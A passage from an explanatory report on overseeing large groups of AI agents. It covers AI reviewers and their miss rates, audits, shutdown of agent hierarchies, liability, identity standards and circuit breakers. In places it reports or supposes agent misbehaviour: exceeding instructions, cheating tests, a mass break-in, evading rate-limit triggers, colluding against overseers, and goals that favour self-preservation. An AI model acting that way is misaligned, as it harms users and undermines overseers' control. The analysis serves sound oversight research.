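Users also avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Warnings don't solve the problem. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code even though a monitor had flagged it.

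People seem to look more closely when there is more to decide. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A supervisor with limited time may therefore do better to review one plan than fifty commands.

### Approving only consequential actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. Checking each of those for a minute would take about 133 hours, whereas checking every action for ten seconds would take nearly 2,800 hours. The irreversible share may be higher outside software engineering, which accounted for almost half the sample. A reversible action can also be serious, for example if an agent gives another agent access to a payroll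 system and nobody remembers to withdraw it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to decide which actions need approval. Claude Code may always read and search files, because this changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because a programmer can restore the earlier version. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to an AI reviewer, which checks them against more than twenty rules. The rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, turning off logs and changing resources that the agent didn't create.

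Anthropic's developers wrote the default rules, and each customer can change them and list the systems it trusts. The AI reviewer judges individual cases. People therefore make many of the decisions before they know what the task will be.

The hardest part is often working out what the user has already agreed to. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the reviewer allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

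The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose a group of agents takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer would stop about 830 dangerous actions and 4,000 harmless ones. If a person had to review every blocked action, more than four in five would be false alarms, and the person might soon approve them all by habit. Claude Code therefore returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. It refers the decision to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

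### AI reviewers

In the experiment with paid testers, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and it did as well late in a session as early on. It also seems to do well in ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept human approval may have been doing riskier work.

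The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Groups of agents need a further check because when an orchestrator gives a worker a task, the instruction looks like a user request to the worker's reviewer. If the orchestrator has misunderstood the user, everything the worker does may look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check each task when the orchestrator hands it over, and check the worker's actions again before the results go back to the orchestrator.

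*Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that agents which monitor other agents can fail in the same ways, and that their failures will do more damage if people have come to rely on them. The objection is strongest when the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose agents take 1,000 dangerous actions and a reviewer misses 100. A second reviewer that also misses 10%, with independent errors, would miss only 10 of those 100. But if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first reviewer, it might miss 60.

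This problem may have appeared in Anthropic's experiment. The human testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer caught, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. Adding the testers would therefore have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. One possible reason for the shortfall is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

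The overlap could be larger when the agent and its reviewer run on models from the same developer, since there is evidence that such models share more errors (section 3). Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands. An agent that chooses a dangerous command itself has already misjudged it, and a reviewer based on a similar model may misjudge it in the same way. Running the reviewer on another developer's model should reduce this risk. An ordinary program is even better when a simple rule is enough, such as a limit on payments.

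### Random audits

A supervisor can also check a random sample of actions after the agents have taken them. If the supervisor checks a share q of all actions and b of the actions are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad action is about 1 − (1 − q)^b.

| Share checked | 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 100 bad actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
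| 26% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Audits are therefore good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. The figures in the table are also for an auditor who recognises every bad action. An auditor who recognised only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would have a 13% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad actions by checking 1% of all actions. But an auditor checks far fewer actions than someone who must approve every one, and can spend longer on each.

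The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. If a supervisor checks 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions are bad, whether the agents took 30,000 actions or 3 million. Still, 1% of 3 million is 30,000 bad actions, so a supervisor who needs a much lower rate has to check many more than 300.

A supervisor can sample single actions, or sample a few agents and check everything they did. Suppose one agent among 10,000 is responsible for all ten bad actions. Sampling 1% of actions has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them, while sampling 1% of agents has only a 1% chance of picking that agent. But an action that looks harmless on its own may be obviously wrong to someone who has read what the agent did before it, so a supervisor might reasonably do some of each.

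Audits happen after an agent acts, so they suit reversible actions. A supervisor can audit a sample of these and require prior approval for the few irreversible ones.

### Checking results instead of steps

GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours, so nobody had to read the 2.7 million messages to trust it. This work would have been the same if 100 agents had found the proof instead of 10,000. Checking the result is therefore the way to supervise a large group that takes the least effort when a reliable verifier exists, but few tasks have one (Section 4).

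A correct result also doesn't show how the agents got it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the agents stayed within their permissions while looking for it, so OpenAI monitored the agents during the run and kept them isolated.

Programmers often treat weaker checks as if they were as reliable as Lean. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent had followed its plan because the plan looked good. But agents may cheat to pass a faulty test, as section 6 described.

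Reading an agent's code is slow, partly because the developer didn't write it. When a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read it all again. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

### Stopping a group and starting it again

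Suppose the bicycle maker from section 2 recalls one of its models and asks an agent to refund the customers. The agent starts five others, one for each region. Each of these starts five more, and each of those starts another five. The group now has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If a supervisor notices that some refunds are ten times too large and stops only the first agent, the other 155 will keep running.

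To stop all the agents, the supervisor needs a record of which agent started which. If one in twenty links in the record is missing, a stop order that follows it will miss about 20 of the 156 agents on average, because each missing link also cuts off every agent further down. The software that launches agents should therefore keep the record, rather than relying on agents to report what they have started. It should also refuse to launch more agents once the supervisor gives a stop order.

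Permissions that expire are a useful backup. If each agent's access to the payment system lasts ten minutes unless the software renews it, an agent that doesn't receive the order can send refunds for at most ten more minutes. The company can also shut off something that all the agents need, such as the payment system itself. This may not stop an outside company's agent that has accepted part of the work and has its own access to money.

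Stopping the agents doesn't recover money they have already paid out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work after irreversible actions. If each of the 125 agents at the lowest level sends two refunds a minute and a supervisor takes five minutes to react, the agents will have sent 1,250 refunds by then.

More time to react would help supervisors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on people who supervise several machines at a distance. More automation improves routine performance, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. The time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. The bicycle maker could therefore hold every refund for half an hour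 before sending the money. Customers would hardly notice the delay, and the supervisor would have time to cancel mistaken refunds.

Restarting can cause new mistakes. An agent that stops after sending a refund but before recording it may send the refund again when it resumes. Each refund needs a unique number so that the payment system can reject a repeat. Someone also has to compare the agents' records with the bank's and find out what went wrong. If a regional agent misread a currency and passed the mistake on to the 30 agents below it, correcting the regional agent alone won't help, because the others still have the wrong instruction in their contexts. Replacing all 31 with fresh agents is safer than correcting each one. The company can then restart a single region with a low payment limit and check its refunds before restarting the rest.

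### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the evidence about daily supervision comes from programmers, who usually have a few agents rather than thousands. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks.

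Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. These questions help a supervisor decide where to look, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Among Anthropic's other customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so people may supervise least closely where agents are most likely to go wrong. Claude made these classifications, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

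Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched agents work. They put more effort into writing instructions, agreeing on a plan and dividing the task into small pieces beforehand. While agents ran, developers relied on warning signs such as an unusually long running time, and some found it easier to restart an agent than to correct it midway. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's figures, since people can interrupt an agent when something looks odd without reading everything it writes. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company.

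Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who worked with several agents. Most ran two to four at once. The most each had run was usually between three and eight, although one person used a cloud service to give small, separate tasks to 20. Participants forgot what they had told each agent, and sometimes discovered that one had been waiting for an answer without anyone noticing.

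The researchers then built a dashboard that planned the work, summarised each agent's progress and showed which agent needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, people using the dashboard completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They could see which agent needed help, but they still had to understand its work before helping it.

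Supervising several agents can also be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 workers in the United States and linked this mental fatigue to more errors and a greater wish to quit. The risk was highest among people who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Because this was a survey, it can't show how much of the fatigue came from the agents and how much from a demanding job.

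### Should large groups be illegal?

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks large groups of agents should be outlawed. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that agents need a person who follows what they do, and that this is possible only for "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or group of people could keep track of more. He rejects leaving the job to other agents, since even researchers who favour this admit they don't yet know how to make it work.

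Davenport's main example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents (see section 6). About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He lists several other break-ins by OpenAI's agents but gives no comparable record for small groups, so his examples don't show how much the risk grows with the size of the group.

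His limit of ten is reasonable for close supervision, and the developers in Long and colleagues' study usually stayed well below it. But the limit depends on how much attention each agent needs. One person can supervise at most ten agents if each needs one minute in every ten, or 96 if each needs five minutes in an eight-hour day. In human organisations, the number of workers one manager can handle is called the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it varies with the goal and the field, and that it should be smaller for sensitive work, where mistakes matter more than the cost of supervision.

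Large organisations also suggest a reply to Davenport. The head of a company with 10,000 employees supervises them through layers of managers, individual spending limits, second approvals for large payments and audits of a sample of the accounts, rather than by reading their messages. Even with Davenport's limit, 1,000 people could each watch ten of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents, and another 111 could supervise those people in three further layers. At $50 an hour, this would cost about $4.9 million for 88 hours, comparable to the several million dollars spent on computing. So people could probably supervise the agents that closely, but few companies would pay for it.

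A company that spends less on supervision has to rely on limiting what agents can do, auditing samples of their work and using AI reviewers. These methods don't work quite as well for agents as for employees. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, and they rarely all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas thousands of copies of one model might. An audit would find such a mistake quickly, but the agents could do a lot of damage first, so limits are more important for agents than for people.

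A ban based on the number of agents would also be hard to write. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not supposed to be a group, and a company could get around the limit by running 1,000 groups of nine. The same ban would have stopped the Navier–Stokes run, even though the agents read a stored copy of the internet and Lean could check the proof. A limit on what agents can do without approval, such as making payments or changing other organisations' systems, would address the danger more directly.

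Davenport's case is strongest for large groups of agents that take irreversible actions on tasks with no reliable verifier. If 10,000 agents negotiated contracts for a company, an audit might find a bad clause only after both sides had signed. The company could require a person to approve every contract, but if each agent negotiated one contract a day and each contract took ten minutes to read, it would need more than 200 people.

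## Who answers for what a group of agents does, and what rules could govern it?

Suppose Ana Ruiz applies for a job with the bicycle maker from section 2. The company's hiring agent asks a screening company's agent for a background check, and that agent asks a records company's agent to search court files. The records agent finds a theft conviction that belongs to a different Ana Ruiz with the same birth year, and returns it as a "possible match". The bicycle maker's form has only a yes/no box for convictions, so the screening agent ticks yes, and the hiring agent turns Ana down.

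All three agents followed their owners' instructions. The records company wanted every possible match, the screening company wanted the customer's form filled in, and the bicycle maker wanted no applicants with convictions. Any of the companies could have prevented the mistake, for example by requiring a full date of birth, and each can now blame the other two.

This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people or agents contribute to a bad outcome that nobody is clearly responsible for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses it alongside the "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm from a machine whose behaviour its maker could neither foresee nor control. Ana's case involves the problem of many hands but not a responsibility gap, because the agents behaved predictably. If the records agent had invented the conviction, the case would involve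 both.

Human organisations reduce the problem with a chain of command. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that groups of agents lack this remedy, because an orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of how its workers reach their results. The nearest person may then get the blame. If a clerk at the bicycle maker had approved 200 rejections that morning, the clerk might be blamed for missing a doubt that the form did not show.

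### What it takes to trace a harm

Ana would first have to find out which companies took part. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a unique identifier that nobody can forge, linked in a central directory to the verified legal identity of its owner. Agents created by other agents would inherit the link. The directory would need regular renewals because, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out, an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies.

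She would also need a record of who asked whom for what, and with which permissions. In her case, it would show that the bicycle maker asked for a yes or no. It could also expose an agent that exceeded its permissions, since each hand-over should narrow them. If Ana agreed to a search of the past seven years, the screening agent can't authorise a search of the past twenty.

Finally, she would need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A common method uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing the text changes the hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so rewriting an old entry breaks the chain. A company that controls its whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so an outsider should keep a copy of the latest one. Even then, the chain can show only that nobody changed an entry after writing it, not that the entry was true when written.

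*AUDITA* (2026), a proposed system for investigating harm by groups of agents, would use such records to work out which actions caused the outcome. One way is to ask what would have happened if a single action had been different. Ana would have got past the check if the form had had a box for "uncertain", if the records agent had required a full date of birth, or if a person had looked into the match. All three companies therefore contributed. Good records can establish this, but not how the law should divide the cost.

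### How far the standards have come

Existing standards can confirm which program is connecting to a service, but they are much worse at showing on whose behalf it acts. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace permission back to the person who first gave it. OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one program limited access to their account on another, handles a single hand-over of permission well, but Ana's case has at least two.

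The A2A protocol lets an agent's operator sign its agent card, but nobody else vouches for what the card contains. Under MCP, records of what an agent did are scattered across the logs of separate tools. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026) still described the two protocols as standardising only sign-in and broad permissions.

Many organisations don't even use the existing standards. In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When agents share a key, a log can show that the key was used, but not which agent used it. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for recording delegations across both protocols, cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which required a sign-in.

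Payments are further ahead. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction, and the system returns a receipt. *Provable Authority* (2026) also describes a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and one from Visa that authenticates agents to merchants. Merchants lose money when an agent buys something its owner never authorised, so they have a strong reason to adopt these standards. Companies have less reason to keep records that would mainly help someone like Ana sue them.

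Systems for linking agents to their legal owners are also at an early stage. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that GLEIF, the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which sets sign-in standards, are among those building identity and human-approval layers for agents. The US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its own agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

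The US standards agency NIST proposed a demonstration project in February 2026 and received over 600 formal responses. In November the project was still only planned, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). It covers agents within enterprises but not external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. A successful demonstration could therefore help the bicycle maker keep track of its own agents without helping it learn much about a stranger's.

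### Four layers of defence

Identity and logging are part of a four-layer framework that Tomašev and colleagues proposed in December 2025 for governing networks of agents, including any network that becomes a patchwork AGI.

| Layer | Main measures | What it might have done for Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Verified identities, activity records, fees for harm, automatic slowdowns, deposits that misbehaving agents lose | Charged the screening company for each wrong "yes" |
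| Minimum safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, isolation, alignment | Admitted only agents that pass on doubts such as "possible match" |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, staged attacks, tools for reconstructing incidents | Noticed that applicants with common names failed unusually often |
| Outside regulation | Liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Given her a clear claim for compensation |

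If each layer independently stopped 80% of harms, only 1 in 625 would get past all four. But the layers are not fully independent, because overseers and courts would rely on the identities and records that the market keeps. A forged identity could therefore defeat several layers at once.

Tomašev and colleagues would separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. But a hiring agent that can't reach court records or send a job offer is useless. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, and settle for a limited set of monitored connections to the outside, with people checking consequential outputs before they take effect. They accept that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate those people, and suggest starting with narrow, controllable uses.

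Safety checks also cost money. Suppose a careful agent charges $1.00 for a background check and a careless one charges 80 cents but does an average of 50 cents' worth of harm per check. The careless agent's total cost is higher, at $1.30, but it will win most of the business if somebody else bears the harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more. That should work when mistakes hurt the customer. The bicycle maker has little reason to pay extra to protect rejected applicants, so here charging the careless agent a fee of 50 cents per check would do more than a certificate. But somebody has to estimate the harm to set the fee, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that this isn't always possible in advance.

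### A fee on redundant entries

Their most detailed example of such a fee concerns a database that many agents search and add to. If one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. The database would therefore charge for each new entry according to how closely it resembles the verified entries already there.

Suppose a redundant entry costs the other agents 2 cents in total, while the agent that adds it gains half a cent by not having to check for duplicates. Without a fee, an agent that adds 1,000 such entries gains $5 and costs the others $20. If the fee is 2 cents multiplied by the similarity, the agent pays 1.9 cents to add an entry that is 95% redundant, which is more than it gains, but only 0.2 cents to add one that is 10% redundant, which is still worth adding.

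However, similar text can be valuable. If the database contains "Ana Ruiz, born 1990, has a conviction for theft", the correction "Ana Ruiz, born 1990, has no conviction for theft" is almost identical and would incur nearly the highest fee. A second source that independently confirms a fact would incur a similar fee. An agent could also reword its copies until they looked new. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each use would need its own way of estimating an entry's value.

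They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. At a tenth of a cent per interaction, an agent that sent 50 messages would pay 5 cents, while the agents that flooded a job system with 2.4 million requests (section 7) would have paid $2,400.

### Automatic slowdowns

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and Tomašev and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for agents. The triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking most of the computing power, or a burst of newly created tools. The response would begin with higher charges or speed limits for the fastest agents and could escalate to pausing all non-essential activity. Work would resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

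For example, a market might normally handle 1,000 transactions a minute, with a system that limits the fastest agents at 3,000 and pauses all nonessential activity at 10,000. If a fault makes activity double every minute, the market reaches the first limit after about 95 seconds and the second after about 200. Without any limits, it would handle about a million transactions a minute after ten minutes, possibly before anyone had read the first alert.

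But agents that know the limit can stay just below it indefinitely, at 2,900 a minute. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend triggers that are hidden and change over time, as in a financial audit. If the operator picked a new secret limit at random between 2,000 and 3,000 each day, agents running at 2,900 would exceed it on about 90% of days. However, secrecy also prevents honest owners from knowing whether a busy day will get their agents slowed down, or whether the operator applies the rule equally to everyone.

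That matters because whoever runs the directory, the records and the circuit breakers would have the power to shut out a competitor by revoking its agents' identities. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture this infrastructure and turn it against its purpose. They call for governors who remain accountable and incorruptible but don't explain how to get them. If separate bodies ran the directory and held the power to pause, capturing one body would at least not give anyone control of both.

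### What trials there have been

The framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues say many of its measures still need to be developed. The closest thing to a trial is a simulation in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026). Most of the simulated agents followed fixed scripts as honest, opportunistic, deceptive or hostile traders. Aiersilan and Savitt measured the agents' total gains and the average estimated chance that an accepted deal was harmful.

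The results look discouraging. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut total gains from 136 to 72, while the chance of harm rose slightly, from 29.4% to 31.3%. Random audits of up to half of all deals made almost no difference. Making agents bear the full cost of the harm they were expected to cause turned a total gain of 262 into a loss of 68, but the chance of harm stayed at 31.5%.

However, the scripted agents couldn't change their behaviour in response to a fee, so these results are poor evidence against fees. In a companion simulation, the system both charged for harm and adjusted its standard for accepting deals, and measured harm fell by 34%.

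Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules reduced total gains by 40% without making the market safer than one with no rules. The comparison is unfair because the market with strict rules had a larger share of badly behaved agents and used different payoffs. Equal harm despite the larger share of such agents might even mean that the rules helped.

The findings on circuit breakers are more useful. A breaker that froze agents at a medium level of harm did better than a stricter or looser one, which suggests operators would have to set the limits by experiment. When some agents were scripted to stay just under the limit, the market had its largest total gains and an above-average rate of harm, much as Tomašev and colleagues feared. The tests with language models were small. Aiersilan and Savitt also cite work by Pierucci and colleagues in which enforcing rules in software suppressed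 collusion far better than putting instructions in the agents' prompts.

### Who should pay

The law of harms treats an AI system as an object, much as it treats a dog, so the system itself can't be liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that owners, manufacturers or users may be liable instead. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework designed for autonomous agents, so courts have to adapt general rules.

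Making each agent's owner liable is the simplest option if the victim can identify the owner. It works well when one agent clearly misbehaved, but in Ana's case each owner could argue that its own agent did a reasonable job. Responsibility is easier to assign when an older law already gives one party the duty. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires background-check companies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, so Ana would probably have a claim against the screening company.

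If the agent was badly designed, the developer is the natural party to hold liable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two routes that legal scholars have suggested: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) lists the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that agents' providers must consider. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the wages someone misses by not getting a job. It is also hard to call any agent in Ana's case defective, since the harm came from how the three worked together.

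The orchestrator's operator, the bicycle maker, has more influence over that fit. It started the chain and designed the form, so it could easily have prevented the mistake. Liability would give it a reason to demand better evidence from the agents it used. Making the operator liable fails when agents deal with one another as equals and nobody is in charge.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents like a company, which is liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. Ana could then claim compensation from the group without proving which member was at fault. But a company has assets and a list of members, whereas the chain of agents that rejected Ana may have existed for only a few seconds. Deposits or compulsory insurance could supply the money. If one check in 100,000 wrongly costs somebody $30,000, a fund must collect 30 cents per check to cover the losses.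 A flat charge would give careless agents no reason to improve, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer premiums that depend on risk.

A court can also hold several companies liable together. Suppose Ana's loss is $30,000, and the court puts 50% of the fault on the screening company, 30% on the bicycle maker and 20% on the records company. The screening company is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, Ana receives $15,000. Under "joint and several" liability, she can claim the full $30,000 from either of the other two companies.

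*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes this rule for companies and users whose careless use of generative AI contributes to a single indivisible harm. In the experiments behind the proposal, mock jurors shifted some of the blame from AI systems to their users, which can reduce victims' compensation. There is precedent in Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit each party's liability to its own share but make exceptions for some environmental harms. The rule protects Ana well, but it could make the records company pay for all the harm when it was only 20% at fault. Ana would also have to prove carelessness.

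*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes adapting American rules on people who act together, under which someone who substantially assists another's wrongdoing can share the liability. Logs of what each party authorised and relied on would serve as evidence. The logs would help under all of these options, so there is a good case for requiring them before the question of liability is settled.

### What current law reaches

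Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to monitor and interrupt them. The Act doesn't list agents as a category of high-risk use, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes, so most aren't covered by this requirement. Employment is on the list, so the bicycle maker's hiring agent would count as high-risk. The screening agent might too, but a general agent for searching court records probably wouldn't.

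The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 will apply to one system at a time. A person overseeing the hiring agent would see a ticked box, with no sign that the records agent's answer was uncertain. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes stable systems with clear boundaries and clearly divided roles, and that making providers disclose information doesn't fix fragmented responsibility.

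Three American states have laws aimed mainly at large developers of frontier models. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
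| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California and New York define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and it addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The harm from Ana's rejection is far below that threshold, whoever built the models.

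### Abilities that arise between companies

SB 53 can also miss a dangerous group of agents because it counts each model's training compute separately. Suppose twenty small companies each run a specialist agent on their own model, which took 10^25 operations to train. Together, the agents can break into the software that controls a power grid, though none could do it alone. The models took 2 × 10^26 operations in total, which is above the law's threshold, but no single model reaches it. SB 53 would not require any of the companies to publish a safety framework or report the incident, even though the group could cause the kind of catastrophe the law is meant to prevent.

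The law reaches further if one of the agents runs on a frontier model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one to which the developer's model would "materially contribute", so the model needn't be the only cause. A large developer should therefore consider what its model might do when combined with others. But it can test only the combinations it thinks of, and agents can behave very differently in a group than alone (section 6). The EU's extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have the same weakness, because they fall on the provider of a single model. An Illinois auditor would likewise examine the developer rather than the network of agents.

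Rules for individual models or large developers therefore cover these abilities only in part. Legislators could add duties for whoever runs a marketplace or directory where agents meet, such as keeping joint records, reporting incidents that involve several companies, and slowing activity in an emergency. An open network may have no such operator, in which case the law could require each agent's owner to keep identity and delegation records in a common format. Those records would help investigators reconstruct what the group did and explain a harm after it happened, but the requirement wouldn't make anyone responsible for testing the group beforehand.

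## Is a group of limited agents safer than one general system?

Agents from twenty companies may together be able to do something dangerous that none of the companies tested for. A single general system at least has one developer, who can test it before anyone uses it. Both Drexler and Tomašev et al. still see safety advantages in dividing work among agents with limited jobs.

### Why limited jobs might be safe

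Many fears about general systems concern goals with no natural end. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's example, from around 1990, of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess. It could pursue that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general pattern instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals all have reason to keep running, become more capable and acquire resources, because these help with almost any long-term goal.

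A translation program has no long-term goal. Its task ends once it has translated the text, so protecting itself from shutdown would only waste time. Drexler adds that developers who train a program to be cheap and fast also train it not to spend effort on anything else, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for passengers. This need not change if the translator becomes more intelligent, because it could use everything it knew to translate the next sentence.

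Drexler thinks large projects can be made up of limited tasks. In an example he takes from Nate Soares, someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and nothing in the instruction stops it from stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Different AI systems could do the technical work, while reviewers, regulators and patients kept their present roles. Nobody would have to write a single instruction that covered everything people care about.

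People could also keep making the most important choices themselves. Drexler accepts that there is pressure to hand control to machines in missile defence and high-speed trading, where a slow response loses. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, so a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options. In a 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a military commander asking for plans that balance the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion in different ways, and then choosing one.

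### Checks between agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group may be "a more governable substrate" than a single general system. A single system makes its decisions inside a model that nobody can fully interpret, whereas a group's work passes between agents, where an operator can record it, slow it down or block it. For example, the operator could require agents that run code to go through a monitored gateway to contact agents that hold private data. Developers can't put a comparable gateway between a single model's knowledge of chemistry and its ability to plan. If some agents in a group suddenly began solving much harder problems or creating many new agents, the operator could also isolate them and limit their computing power. This is a design argument, and Tomašev and colleagues don't compare a group with a single system in an experiment.

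Agents can also check one another, unless they conspire to deceive the people who rely on them. Drexler thinks such a conspiracy would be fragile among many agents that have different histories and jobs and judge each case without remembering earlier ones, if any one of them could expose the deception. Suppose ten critics review a deceptive plan, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. All ten will go along about 11% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

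### The pressure to give agents more freedom

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only advise people will lose out to systems that act. One reason is speed. Suppose a project takes agents ten hours and then needs an hour of a manager's time. Leaving out the manager would save about 9% of the total time, but it would save about 86% if better agents finished their part in ten minutes. Drexler may therefore be right that people have little reason to give up strategic decisions today, even if the temptation grows as agents improve, as Branwen argues.

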